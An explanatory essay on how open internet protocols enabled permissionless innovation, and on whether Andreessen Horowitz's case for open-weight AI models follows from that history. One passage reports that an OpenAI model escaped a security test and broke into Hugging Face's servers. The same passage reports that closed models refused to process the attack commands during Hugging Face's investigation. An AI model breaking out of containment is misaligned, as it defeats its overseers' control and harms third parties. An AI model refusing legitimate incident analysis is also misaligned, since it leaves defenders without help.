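# Open internet protocols as a model for open-weight AI

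## How did open internet protocols let people build without permission?

The internet runs on published rules, such as TCP/IP and HTTP, that anyone may use without asking or paying. Some AI models are open in a related way, since anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and others cite the internet's history to argue that governments should not require licenses for such models. Critics reply that a trained model is fundamentally different from a protocol.

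A protocol is a set of written rules for how computers exchange messages, and anyone who has the text can write software that follows it. An open standard is a published specification that anyone may implement without permission and, usually, without a fee. A fee can apply when a standard relies on patented technology. Carpenter (1996), in *Architectural Principles of the Internet*, advised designers to prefer unpatented technology but to accept a patent if its holder offers everyone reasonable terms. Shared standards give interoperability, the ability of products from different makers to work together or replace one another. An open standard doesn't require open-source software, which is software whose source code anyone may use, study, change and share. For example, a company can sell a browser that follows the published rules exactly but keep its source code secret.

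An AI model's weights are the numbers set during training that determine its output. An open-weight model has weights that others can download and run, though its training data usually isn't released. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its behaviour. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through a service run by the developer or a partner.

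"Licence" has two senses here. A copyright licence states the terms on which an owner lets others use software or weights, while government licensing requires developers to get official approval to build or release a model. "Permissionless innovation", a phrase central to the argument, means building and releasing something new without first getting approval from a network owner, a supplier or a government. The lessons from the internet's history are different for each of these gatekeepers.

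### One web request, step by step

When someone clicks a link, the browser writes a short message in HTTP, the Hypertext Transfer Protocol. *HTTP/1.1*, the current standard by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, gives an example whose first line is `GET /where?q=now HTTP/1.1`. `GET` is the instruction to fetch a page, `/where?q=now` identifies the page, and `HTTP/1.1` is the version of the rules the browser is following. A second line names the host, and the server must answer with an error if that line is missing. The rules are this strict because the people who write browsers may never meet the people who write servers.

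HTTP doesn't specify how to get those characters across the world, so the browser hands them to the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which runs as software on both end machines. Eddy's *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)* describes how the sending machine packs data into segments, each with a sequence number, a checksum for detecting damage, and a port number that identifies the service it is meant for (80 for the Web). A short request fits in one segment, but the page that comes back may need hundreds. Suppose the server sends 3,000 bytes in three segments, numbered 1, 1001 and 2001 after the first byte in each, and the middle one is lost. The browser's machine keeps acknowledging 1001, the next byte it expects, until the server's machine resends the missing segment. The browser then receives an unbroken stream, with no sign of the loss.

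Each segment travels inside a datagram, the basic unit of the Internet Protocol (IP). *Internet Protocol* (Postel, 1981) describes how a gateway, now called a router, handles datagrams. The router removes the wrapping added by the network the datagram came from, reads the destination address in the header, picks the next network, adds that network's wrapping and sends the datagram on. It also lowers a counter in the header and discards any datagram whose counter has reached zero, so that undelivered datagrams don't circulate forever. The router treats each datagram independently and doesn't acknowledge it, resend it or check its data for errors.

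Engineers call this arrangement layering. Each protocol uses the one beneath it and works the same way regardless of what the one above is for. As a result, Postel noted, in routers "the higher level protocols need not be implemented", so a router built for email and file transfer could carry web pages without alteration.

When Tim Berners-Lee, a British physicist at the European laboratory CERN, invented the World Wide Web in 1989, he needed a set of rules, a server program and a browser, all of which ran on machines at the edges of the network. Nobody in between had to install, approve or notice them. Berners-Lee (2017) recalled in *Act now to save the internet as we know it* that he didn't have to "pay a fee, or ask anyone for permission".

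The design rule behind this is the end-to-end principle: a network should mainly carry data and leave most functions to the machines at its edges. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984), the classic statement of the principle, argues for it mainly on grounds of correctness and efficiency rather than freedom to innovate. When a file moves from computer A to computer B, the disk may misread it, the software may garble it while copying, memory may introduce an error, the network may drop or change a packet, and either machine may crash halfway. A perfectly reliable network removes only one of those dangers. The program at B still has to reread the finished copy, compute a checksum and compare it with the original's. Once it does that, extra reliability inside the network only reduces the number of retries. At MIT, programmers trusted a network that checked every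 packet on every hop, but one gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while it held the data between hops. The errors corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and people had to compare files with old printouts by hand.

Another observation in the same paper explains the link to permissionless building. Designers often specify a network before they know what it will carry, so they are tempted to help future users by building in more functions than necessary. Every application then bears the overhead of those functions, including the applications they harm. A live voice call, for instance, works better with a slightly damaged packet than with a perfect one that arrives late. A network that guaranteed perfect delivery would have suited file transfer but spoiled telephony. Saltzer and colleagues didn't predict the Web, but a network designed with few assumptions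 about its traffic suited it well.

They also called their argument a guideline and "not an absolute rule", and practice has drifted from it. Moors's *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"* lists firewalls, caches and address translation among the developments that challenged it. These devices inside the network block, store or rewrite traffic, and a new application today may well have to get past them.

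### TCP/IP against OSI

In the 1980s it was not obvious that TCP/IP would beat its rival, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a complete set of standards in seven layers that committees of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began working out in the late 1970s. IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* (2013), by the historian Andrew Russell, describes how computer makers, telephone companies and European governments backed OSI. The US government also backed it for a while. In 1988 the Department of Commerce told federal agencies that the computers they bought after August 1990 had to use OSI. According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), governments in almost every country actively opposed the internet protocols, which they saw as non-standard American technology.

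By the mid-1990s TCP/IP had won anyway, partly because of price. Anyone could implement the internet protocols for free, while equipment makers had to buy paper copies of the OSI standards from ISO, one at a time. Marc Levilion, an IBM engineer in France, remembered the choice as between something more complete but expensive and something "free, available, you just have to load it".

OSI, which lost out to TCP/IP, was also open, and in one respect more so. Its rules let any interested party take part in drafting the standards, and many did. Delegates argued over "you will comply" against "you should comply". Computer engineers wanted independent datagrams, telephone engineers wanted something closer to a reserved line, and the committees settled the matter by including both. Russell argues in IEEE Spectrum that this openness was OSI's fatal flaw. TCP/IP, by contrast, took shape among a small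 circle of contractors to ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In those years, its finished text and working code were open, but the drafting was much less so.

Openness of either kind is not the only explanation. In *OSI*, a comment on Russell's article, Chiappa (2013), who remembered the events, finds the article mostly accurate but thinks it dwells too much on the standards process. TCP/IP had a head start, and people join the network where they can already reach the most others. Public money provided some of that head start. ARPA and another defence agency paid researchers to build the protocols into popular operating systems, including Berkeley's version of Unix. On 1 January 1983, ARPA stopped supporting the older protocol on its own network, which left its contractors little choice but to switch. A paper standard costs little compared with developing network equipment,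 so the free, government-funded code probably mattered more than the free documents.

Accounts also differ on how the internet's engineers behaved once they were ahead. In 1992 they rejected an OSI protocol that their own leaders had favoured as the next version of IP. Russell attributes this to bias against OSI. In *OSI*, Crocker (2013), who sat on the internet's standards steering group at the time, calls that a "gross mischaracterization". He thinks the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance, and that the engineers revolted because a senior board picked it before the community had finished comparing the candidates. On his account, they were defending their say in the process, a kind of openness the early TCP/IP years had mostly lacked.

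### The Web against Gopher

The contest between the Web and Gopher is a closer comparison, since both ran over the same network and neither required changes to its routers. Gopher let users browse text menus of documents on distant machines. A team at the University of Minnesota released it in April 1991. According to Fortune (2016), the team had been told to stop working on it. Gopher spread fast and, according to *Gopher Protocol*, a page on Minnesota's computing history, peaked at 6,958 servers, two and a half times as many as its closest competitor. It also carried early copies of the Web's software.

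In spring 1993 the University of Minnesota announced that it would charge some users of Gopher. Its copyright notice (University of Minnesota, 1993) allowed free copying and modification for non-commercial purposes but required specific permission for commercial use. CERN, by contrast, put the Web's basic browser, basic server and library of common code into the public domain on 30 April. CircleID quotes the document: "CERN relinquishes all intellectual property rights to this code". CERN reports that by late 1993 there were over 500 web servers and the Web made up 1% of internet traffic. By the following spring the Web carried more traffic than Gopher.

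An entry in VDict (2001), an online dictionary, cites Berners-Lee's book *Weaving the Web* for the view that the licence fee did more to drive people away than the protocol's technical limits. Berners-Lee was not a neutral observer, but there was a backlash, and many users saw the fee as a betrayal of the internet's ethics.

The fee Minnesota had announced was narrower than people feared, though. That September, Mark McCahill, who led the Gopher team, wrote to a journalist to correct an article saying that anyone who built a Gopher server would owe the university money. The fee applied to commercial sites running the university's own server software (McCahill, 1993, *article in september 20th issue of INFOWORLD*). Other people had written Gopher servers and could set whatever terms they liked, so the protocol was as open after the announcement as before it. If the fee hurt Gopher, it did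 so through one popular program and through worry about what the university might charge for next. A protocol that is free for anyone to use can still lose its builders if they stop trusting whoever makes the best software for it.

CERN learned that a licence protected the Web as open software better than releasing the code into the public domain. Public-domain code has no owner, so any company can take it and claim its own version. For the next release, in November 1994, CERN kept the copyright and granted everyone a perpetual and irrevocable right to use and modify the software for free, provided they credited the laboratory.

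The fee was not the only change in 1993 and 1994. Fortune points to faster modems and better browsers, which made a plain-text system look dull. A newspaper retrospective, *The U's Gopher system was the early way around the Net*, maintains that the Web had already taken over by the time the university began charging. That is hard to reconcile with CERN's figure, which put the Web at 1% of traffic at the end of 1993, unless the university began collecting the fee long after announcing it. Because the fee and the better browsers arrived within about a year of each other, this one case can't separate their effects. The fee seems to have hurt Gopher, but the Web might well have won without it.

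### What the government paid for, forbade and required

Public funding, not the market, produced the free protocols. Postel's specification of IP was written under a Defense Department programme, and the long public subsidy meant nobody needed to charge for TCP/IP.

Public funding of the American internet came with restrictions on its use. From the late 1980s, the main long-distance network was NSFNET, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) sponsored for research and education. Kahin (1990), in *Commercialization of the Internet*, reports that the NSF paid less than $3 million of its roughly $10 million annual cost, the State of Michigan added $1 million, and IBM and MCI contributed services for the rest. The networks it served used it free of charge, but the policy of the NSF (1992) ruled out most for-profit activity, extensive private business and "advertising of any kind". In 1992,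 someone could write the software for an online shop without permission, but had to find a route for its orders that avoided NSFNET.

The limits on commercial traffic loosened in stages. In 1991, commercial networks set up their own exchange point to pass traffic directly to each other, according to the Internet Society's *Happy Birthday, Backbone*. Curran (2015), who was involved at the time, recalls in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic* that the NSF's side came to presume that year that a company's connection served research. Curran also recalls that purely commercial traffic kept causing minor routing problems until commercial backbones took over in 1994. Kahin's report notes a drawback of government support, which is that a free backbone discouraged private firms from investing in their own.

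All of this ran over the telephone system, where the government's role was to compel AT&T to accept other companies' devices. IP can carry any kind of data, but that would have helped households little if AT&T, which held a near-monopoly, could decide what they plugged into the wall. AT&T's published terms banned any device it had not supplied. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone and radio regulator, struck down the ban in a case about the Carterfone, a device that linked mobile radios to telephone lines. Oxman (1999), in *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet*, argues that the internet probably could not have developed without the equipment rules that followed in 1975, because they let people buy a modem from any maker and connect it. He says that makers needed no prior permission, but the same passage mentions the FCC's registration and certification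 procedures, a light form of approval that required equipment to meet technical limits protecting the network.

The FCC's Computer Inquiries took a similar approach to services. According to History of Computer Communications, FCC staff had noticed that computer users wanted to use telephone lines in ways that AT&T had consistently fought. The first inquiry began in 1966 and ended in 1971 with two decisions. The FCC would not regulate companies that processed data over telephone lines as common carriers, which must serve all comers on published terms. Telephone companies could also sell data services, but only through a separate affiliate, and they had to treat rival data firms exactly as they treated that affiliate. The second inquiry, decided in 1980, made this a general distinction between "basic" transmission, which the FCC regulated, and "enhanced" services that ran on top of it, which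 the FCC did not regulate. In the early 1980s the FCC also exempted enhanced services from the access charges that long-distance companies paid, and Oxman credits that exemption for unlimited dial-up access at about $20 a month.

Oxman was a lawyer at the FCC giving his own views, and one should expect him to think well of the agency. Cannon (2003), in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries*, reaches a milder version of the same conclusion, that the inquiries didn't invent the internet but certainly contributed to its success. "Unregulation" is an odd name for the policy, because the FCC could leave data services alone only by quite heavily regulating the company whose network carried them. Berners-Lee's remark about needing nobody's permission fits the same pattern, since he made it in an appeal to the FCC to keep its net neutrality rules, which required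 internet providers to treat all traffic equally.

Building on the internet was "permissionless" in the sense that a person with an idea for a new service did not have to persuade the operators of the network in between, whose routers needed no changes, or negotiate with the people who wrote the rules. Some rules and authorities remained. A central registry assigned the code numbers that protocols rely on, and a product that left out required parts of a standard could not claim to conform to it. For years a public funder decided which uses were acceptable on the main backbone. The design also left security largely to the machines at the edges, and the resulting failures became familiar.

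The United States never required a licence to write a browser or run a web server. That was a result of government policy, not of TCP/IP's design. The FCC had concluded that it could regulate any service offered over wires, but it chose not to regulate data processing after finding that the market was competitive and had no "natural or economic barriers" to entry.

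## How did Andreessen Horowitz turn this history into a case for open models?

Andreessen Horowitz began making this case to legislators in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT prompted many proposals to regulate AI. Over the next three years, its partners and lawyers repeated it to a House of Lords committee, the US Senate, federal agencies, the White House and newspaper readers. They consistently argued that the internet was built on open technology, so governments should let people build and share open AI models without special restrictions.

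### The texts of 2023 and 2024

The earliest text went to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, which took evidence between July and September 2023, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. In *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, the firm argued that university researchers can't afford the computing power to build such models and could not take part without open ones. It added that overbearing rules would help China reshape the technology.

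Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, credited open source with the internet's success at a U.S. Senate forum on 24 October 2023 (*Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*). His colleague Martin Casado repeated the passage almost word for word at another Senate forum six weeks later. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, Casado (2023) called open source "the reason the internet has succeeded far beyond our imagination" and warned against prohibiting or inhibiting it in AI. He argued that doing so would leave fewer people able to search for flaws, give a few large corporations control of the technology, and deny academics access to models they couldn't afford to build. He also claimed that the industry had recently solved the problem of explaining how models reason. He feared that "incumbent behemoths" would exploit licensing to push startups aside.

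In February 2024 the US telecommunications agency, the NTIA, asked the public about the risks and benefits of open-weight models. Andreessen Horowitz replied under its legal name, AH Capital Management. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, the firm urged the agency to be wary of general claims about the dangers of open models, especially from AI companies trying to protect themselves from competition.

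On 29 April that year, the Department of Homeland Security announced a board to advise it on AI safety, and none of the 22 members represented a startup. In a Wall Street Journal op-ed later that year, two members of the firm concluded that safety was a pretext and that the real purpose of AI regulation was "to suppress open-source innovation". They compared this with Microsoft's attacks on Linux, a free operating system, in the 1990s and early 2000s. They asked the government to give "little tech", the firm's name for startups, a seat at the table.

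Jai Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal officer, made a similar accusation in The Information in 2024. He wrote that large technology companies had used the Senate forums to promote licensing that would largely cut out their competitors. The analogy to the internet appears in the article's subtitle, "Open-source software undergirds the internet; it will work for AI."

### Protocols and programs

Andreessen's statement, Casado's statement and the op-ed are about open source, and the op-ed also refers to "the open internet". None of them mentions TCP/IP or HTTP, and neither do the firm's main texts of 2026.

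Chris Dixon, who runs the firm's cryptocurrency arm, is the a16z author who does write about protocols. SoBrief's summary of his 2024 book, *Read Write Own*, lists HTTP alongside the protocols for email and website subscriptions. But the book, which is the firm's longest treatment of open protocols, presents blockchains as their successors rather than open models. Blockchains are shared ledgers that many computers maintain together, and AI is one of the things Dixon hopes people will build on them.

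An open standard lets different programs work with each other, while open source lets people copy and change a particular program. The two are easy to confuse because the internet uses both.

If Minnesota's fee hurt Gopher, it did so by raising doubts about a program rather than the protocol. Free working code also helped TCP/IP beat OSI, another open standard. Both episodes support a16z's case, since they suggest that free software mattered at least as much as free specifications. But they don't show that something will have the effects of a protocol just because people can download it.

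The distinction also affects what a government should do. O'Reilly's *Why open source matters for AI* argues that as models become interchangeable, competition moves to "context", the information a model works with, and that open ways of reaching that context would open the market whether or not the weights are open. On that view, AI's closest equivalent to HTTP would be a standard for connecting models to data, which closed models could also use. Andreessen Horowitz's *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025) asks for both kinds of openness, with separate requests for funding for open-source AI research and investment in interoperability standards.

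### The argument in four steps

Put together, the texts make an argument with four premises:

1. An open base of shared technology caused the internet's success.
2. Established companies used fears about security to hold that open base back.
3. Open models play the same part in AI.
4. Government licensing would shut out startups and volunteers, because large companies can afford to comply and small groups can't.

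If all four hold, governments should not require licences for open models. The first two are claims about history, and both are weaker than the firm's wording suggests.

Casado's account of "the reason" leaves out the government, which paid for the free protocols and opened AT&T's lines to other companies' equipment. Steve Case, who co-founded America Online in 1985 and spoke at the same forum as Andreessen, remembered government as a partner. In *Written Statement by Steve Case* (2023), he described working with Congress "to put policies in place that enabled the Internet". Openness was also not enough by itself, since OSI was open too and did poorly.

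*Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) cites an economist's estimate that open-source software is worth $8.8 trillion and a study that found open-source code in up to 98% of codebases. These figures show how much of today's software depends on open source, but not how the internet would have grown without it.

The history supports a more modest claim, that openness was one of several conditions for the internet's success and public money was another. The firm's own requests fit this claim rather well. In 2025 a16z asked the federal government to set up a cluster of about 10,000 advanced chips and give researchers, nonprofits and startups affordable access to it. It cited national laboratories and land-grant universities as precedents, though ARPA would also have been one.

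### Microsoft and the open internet

The evidence about security fears comes from the op-ed in The Wall Street Journal, which gives three examples from Microsoft. Steve Ballmer, its former chief executive, asked why code by "some hacker in China" should have a better pedigree than code from a controlled process. He also called Linux a cancer "in an intellectual property sense", and Bill Gates warned that open-source software would expose users to intellectual property problems. Only Ballmer's question concerns security. None of the examples shows Microsoft asking a government to restrict Linux, which is the behaviour the op-ed alleges in AI.

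They then conclude, "Because the open-source community pushed back, we have the open internet". The dates don't support this. ARPA moved its network to TCP/IP in 1983, and CERN gave away the Web's basic code in 1993. Both technologies became open without a victory over Microsoft.

A more defensible version is that open-source developers helped keep the internet open. Even though HTTP remained free, a company that controlled most browsers could add private features until websites stopped working properly in other browsers. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, tells Mozilla's own history this way. He recalls a single firm's attempt to control how people reached the web and credits open-source developers with defeating it. Krikorian is not neutral, since Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, and his story is about browsers rather than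 Linux, but it supports the idea that open protocols need independent software to stay useful.

AT&T is probably a better example than Microsoft of an incumbent using rules against newcomers, so it supports a16z's suspicion of incumbents. But a regulator opened the market in that case, partly through a registration scheme, which weakens a16z's reasons for distrusting regulators.

### Large platforms on open protocols

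The firm also presents openness as a remedy for concentrated power, though the internet's record on this is poor. Dixon himself writes in *The Read Write Own Manifesto* that early networks such as email and the web were open to anyone, but that from the mid-2000s a small group of companies "wrenched control away". He notes that app stores now charge up to 30% on payments, more than ten times the norm in the payments industry.

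Dixon attributes this to who controls each network. Nobody owns email, so independent developers can write software for it and people can choose among their programs. Twitter ran over the same internet, but the company controlled the service. In a16z crypto's *16 insights from New York Times bestseller Read Write Own*, he points out that such a company can change its terms or decide who has access at any time. Every new user makes the service more valuable, and that value goes to the company. TCP/IP and HTTP don't prevent this, because they only govern how data travels.

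He proposes blockchains, which he thinks can bind a network to rules that no company can later rewrite. He calls them "a non-consensus bet", and he invests in them. His account of the problem doesn't depend on blockchains solving it, though, and it complicates his colleagues' case for open models. If companies could build closed networks on open protocols, they can presumably build closed services on open models.

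Companies have already done the equivalent with open-source software. *Open Source is Discrimination* (2021) observes that Amazon used it to build a closed cloud platform and Facebook used it to build a closed social network. Anyone may read and copy the open code, but most people use it on someone else's computers. The writer Cory Doctorow, in a passage that Techrights (2025) reposted, complains that Google, Apple, Microsoft and Facebook alone decide whether to run the code and how to configure it.

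Shreeharsh Kelkar explains in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot* (October 2026) that access to source code gave users control in the first decades of computing because most users were research labs and other organisations that did much of their own programming. Free software later promised freedom to computer users in general, but in Kelkar's view the movement ended up freeing developers instead. He sees this as something that happened as the world around open source changed, not as a betrayal. He advises supporters of open-weight AI to decide whom they want to free, since people who use the same means may have different goals.

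By that test, a16z's case is fairly clear, since the firm mainly wants to free developers, above all those at startups. The history supports that case, but it gives much less support to Casado's broader promise that open-source AI would keep control away from "an exclusive elite".

Meredith Whittaker is the president of Signal, a messaging service whose software is open source, but she thinks the broader promise fails for AI. In *Open Source*, Whittaker (2026) calls the transfer of open source's reputation to AI "narrative arbitrage". She grants that open models are useful: a company can run one on its own premises and keep its data confidential, and Signal uses a small one to blur faces in photographs. But building and running large models still takes huge amounts of data, labour and infrastructure, and the companies that have these also have the distribution networks.

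*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) adds that open source often depends on company sponsorship, paid employment and subsidies, even though it can look like a spontaneous gift economy, and that this support is breaking down for the largest AI models. A volunteer can write a web server in the evenings, but training a leading model requires a sponsor, which can stop releasing the weights of new versions.

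### Interests on both sides

In its 2025 submission, a16z disclosed its stake in open models, describing itself as "a leading investor in startups and open-source AI developers". Those startups also gain from free models they can build on. The firm has money in closed models too. TechCrunch's *Marc Andreessen says AI model makers are in a race to the bottom* notes that it is an investor in OpenAI.

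The op-ed accuses the closed labs of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape regulation to protect themselves. It quotes leaders of Microsoft, OpenAI and Google DeepMind favouring stronger controls or warning about open models. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) present regulatory capture as a general law of business and don't mention open source. They write that successful startups become incumbents and then "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by helping to create rules that newcomers can't meet.

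The suspicion is reasonable, and people other than investors share it. The Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* makes a similar accusation on behalf of activists under authoritarian governments. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024), which received evidence from a16z, saw both open and closed developers as seeking rules that would benefit them.

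But a commercial motive doesn't make a warning false. The op-ed quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that once an open model is released, there is "no real recourse to pull it back". Two years later a16z conceded the same point in an industry letter it signed. Regulatory capture also doesn't explain why some of the warnings came from people with no closed model to sell. Ramaswamy and Perault themselves mention the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who compared releasing large models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack.

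The charge of pretext would be stronger if the risks were known to be negligible. The op-ed says that studies from Stanford and RAND, a research institute, find open models no riskier than closed ones. Stanford researchers were more careful when they wrote to the NTIA that March. Stanford HAI (2024) asked the agency to consider marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add beyond closed models and existing tools such as search engines. Marginal risk is a way to measure the danger, but proposing it doesn't establish how large the danger is.

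Microsoft, an incumbent, is the villain in the op-ed's history, but according to Neowin it has issued a joint statement with a16z supporting rules that favour open-source AI.

### From startups to China

China was part of the argument from the start. In 2023 Casado warned that overbearing regulation could cost America its lead, but he thought the United States still held "a distinct edge". By March 2025 national competition had become central. *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) offered the White House a "competitiveness agenda" in which startups would help America keep its lead.

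Ramaswamy and Perault's April 2026 policy paper starts from the opposite position, that China is ahead in open models. They report that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. A study by a16z and OpenRouter put open Chinese models at up to 30% of all AI use in some weeks of 2025. Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, had passed 700 million downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Ramaswamy and Perault fear that China will supply the "default layer" on which everyone else builds.

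Their requests are also broader than those of 2023. They want governments to buy open-source tools, fund them and provide public computing power. They want lawmakers to "ban the bans" and to avoid rules that open developers cannot follow, such as a duty to revoke a licence that is irrevocable by design. They would hold the person or company that uses a model to cause harm responsible, rather than the model's developer.

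Andreessen Horowitz partly blames American scepticism for China's lead, arguing that talk of restrictions scared developers away from open releases. That may be true, but the firm names no developer who kept a model closed for this reason, and it says the restrictive proposals it discusses failed.

The industry letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), followed on 24 July 2026. It had 25 signatories, including a16z, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Mozilla. PingCAP, a database company, reports that the number doubled within a day. The letter opens by citing the open-source pioneers of the 1980s, whose successors' software "now supports most of the internet". It calls for wider access to computing power, investment in shared training data and tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. It doesn't name China, though it warns against driving innovation overseas. Nvidia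 sells the chips that many of these models run on, so it has an interest in their spread too. According to Mozilla, Washington had considered a ban and decided against it by September.

The new emphasis fits poorly with the older analogy. Engineers abroad could adopt TCP/IP despite its American origin and write software for it without depending on the US government. If open models were like that, it would matter little whether the most popular one came from Alibaba. Ramaswamy and Perault think it matters a great deal, because whoever supplies the models can influence the "incentives and norms" of what people build on them. They may be right, but that would mean a model carries its maker's influence in a way that a set of rules for moving data does not.

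## Are model weights like a protocol?

Model weights have some of the qualities that made protocols useful. They cost almost nothing to copy, and people can use them without contacting whoever made them, including for purposes the maker never considered. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It also describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone, even without a signal.

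People who use a closed model depend on its developer's decisions about what to refuse. *America Should Out-Open China*, by the cryptocurrency policy group Coin Center, gives an example from 2026. An OpenAI model escaped from a security test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face first investigated with closed models, but they wouldn't process the attack commands, so it finished the investigation with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model running on its own machines.

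Using a model's weights costs much more than copying them. *If open source is to win, it must go public* lists computing power, further training, deployment and oversight among the needs of a model that only a few organisations can supply. Small models run on modest hardware, with some loss of quality. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the leader on one widely used index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scores 23 points below.

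Some developers also reintroduce the need for permission through the copyright licence. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a very large model, with open weights in July 2026. Its licence, quoted in Willison (2026), requires a business that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if its group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. Many other models have no licence at all, which leaves users unsure what they may do. The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* reports a survey in which about half of the models lacked one.

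Anyone who disliked Minnesota's terms for its Gopher software could write another Gopher server. Nobody outside Moonshot can write another Kimi K3.

### A specification and a finished product

A programmer who has read the HTTP standard can write a basic client in a few dozen lines of code, without using any code from an existing browser. The program opens a connection, sends the request line, the host's name and a blank line, and reads the response.

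A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up 5.6 terabytes at the same precision. Training produces these numbers, and no specification tells a programmer which ones to write. Anyone who wants to reproduce them needs the data, the code, the settings and the hardware. aicentral's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* calls published weights "the finished product" and notes that the rest typically stays private.

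A reader of the Linux news site LWN, cpitrat (2024), compared weights to the machine code that a computer runs, training data to the source code, and the training procedure to the instructions for building the program. The European Open Source AI Index notes, however, that some people count only the training code as a model's "source", while others insist on the data as well. Under either definition, the weights are the output of training.

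Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma make the fullest version of this argument in *Open-Access AI* (2024). They describe training as lossy compression, which shrinks data by permanently discarding some of it. They compare a model to a cake, because nobody can take a cake apart and learn for certain what went into it and how the baker made it.

The best reply is that weights are much easier to change than machine code. Nobel and colleagues themselves describe fine-tuning a general model on Stephen Sondheim's musicals so that it writes lyrics in his style. This fine-tuning requires the weights and the lyrics, but not the original training data. Many businesses want no other kind of modification. But fine-tuning doesn't let them change the model's basic design or remove something from its original training data, while a protocol's users have no equivalent limit.

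Developers can also imitate a model without its weights, even a closed one, by training a new model on its answers, which is known as distillation. One tester quoted in *On Kimi K3*, on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, found that K3 identified itself as Anthropic's Claude about one time in ten. Nathan Lambert, who has built open models, thinks distillation explains at most a fairly small part of K3's quality (*Kimi K3*, Interconnects). A distilled model only resembles the original, whereas two programs written from the HTTP standard can exchange messages reliably because both follow the same text.

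### What inspection reveals

The industry letter of July 2026 says that anyone can "inspect" open weights. The copy published by Microsoft (2026) also credits open-source software with creating "a shared foundation of knowledge". Source code creates shared knowledge because people can read it. A programmer who finds a fault can often trace it to particular lines, work out why they fail and learn how to avoid the mistake elsewhere.

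A file of model weights contains billions of numbers and no explanation of what they do. Nobel and colleagues give the example of some models overusing the word "delve". The habit may come from formal Nigerian English in the training text, but without that text, outsiders can only guess.

In 2026, experts still couldn't examine a downloaded model and say what it would do, although Casado had told the Senate in 2023 that the industry had recently solved the problem of explaining how models reason. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, the Stanford computer scientist James Landay warned organisations about models of uncertain origin because "we might not know what's in there". He was also unsure whether such models might send users' data back to their makers. Weights can't open a network connection by themselves, but a model that controls other software could,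 and reading the weights wouldn't show whether it would. Interconnects adds that even measuring everything a model can do is getting harder.

The weaker claim, that open weights help outsiders study models, is sound. Researchers can run any test on their own copy and publish the results, while the developer of a closed model decides how much access they get. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, calls open models "a lifeline for academic research", including his own at Cornell.

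### Patches, forks and papers

Open-source projects improve because outsiders contribute work back to them. Nobel and colleagues explain this through two practices. In a pull request, someone proposes a change and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Intel and AMD, for instance, regularly send in the code that makes Linux run well on their chips, and every Linux user benefits. In a fork, someone copies the whole project and takes it in a new direction, as Apple did when it built the core of its operating systems from older open-source code.

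They argue that neither reviewing proposed changes nor forking carries over to models with only open weights. A maintainer can read a proposed change to Linux and predict roughly what it will do, but nobody can do that with a few million altered weights. A fine-tuned model isn't a full fork, because its owner can't rebuild it on a different design and has to redo the tuning when the original developer releases a better version.

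In August 2026 Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The best-known developers choose not to publish this information, although it is possible to do so. Mozilla also mentions a Swiss public consortium that published its model's weights, data and training code.

Nobel and colleagues were less accurate in predicting in 2024 that Meta would keep control over what came after its Llama models by withholding its data. Meta did keep control of Llama, but rivals could train their own models without Meta's data, and developers moved to those. UC Today reports that Alibaba's Qwen overtook Llama in February 2026 as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, with 942 million downloads to 476 million.

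They also learned from each other's papers. Interconnects traces one technique, a more efficient way for a model to keep track of long texts, from research published in late 2024 to Kimi K3 less than two years later. Alibaba, Nvidia and the American institute Ai2 all adopted related designs, and much of the early work came from universities. Such papers are more like protocol specifications than model weights are, because people can read them and write their own implementations. A lab can also publish its methods while keeping its weights closed.

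### Whether popularity makes a model more useful

The first web browser was of little use until there were servers to visit, and each new server made every browser more valuable. A model's usefulness doesn't depend on adoption in this way, since someone who runs Qwen on a laptop gets the same answers no matter how many other people use it.

Popularity has indirect benefits. A widely used model attracts tools, tuned versions and people who know its quirks. It also attracts competing hosts. Willison found seven companies already offering Kimi K3 through one marketplace on the day its weights came out. The model is like a protocol in this respect, because a customer unhappy with one host can use the same model on another. Nobel and colleagues also expect open models to give developers a common base for building compatible products.

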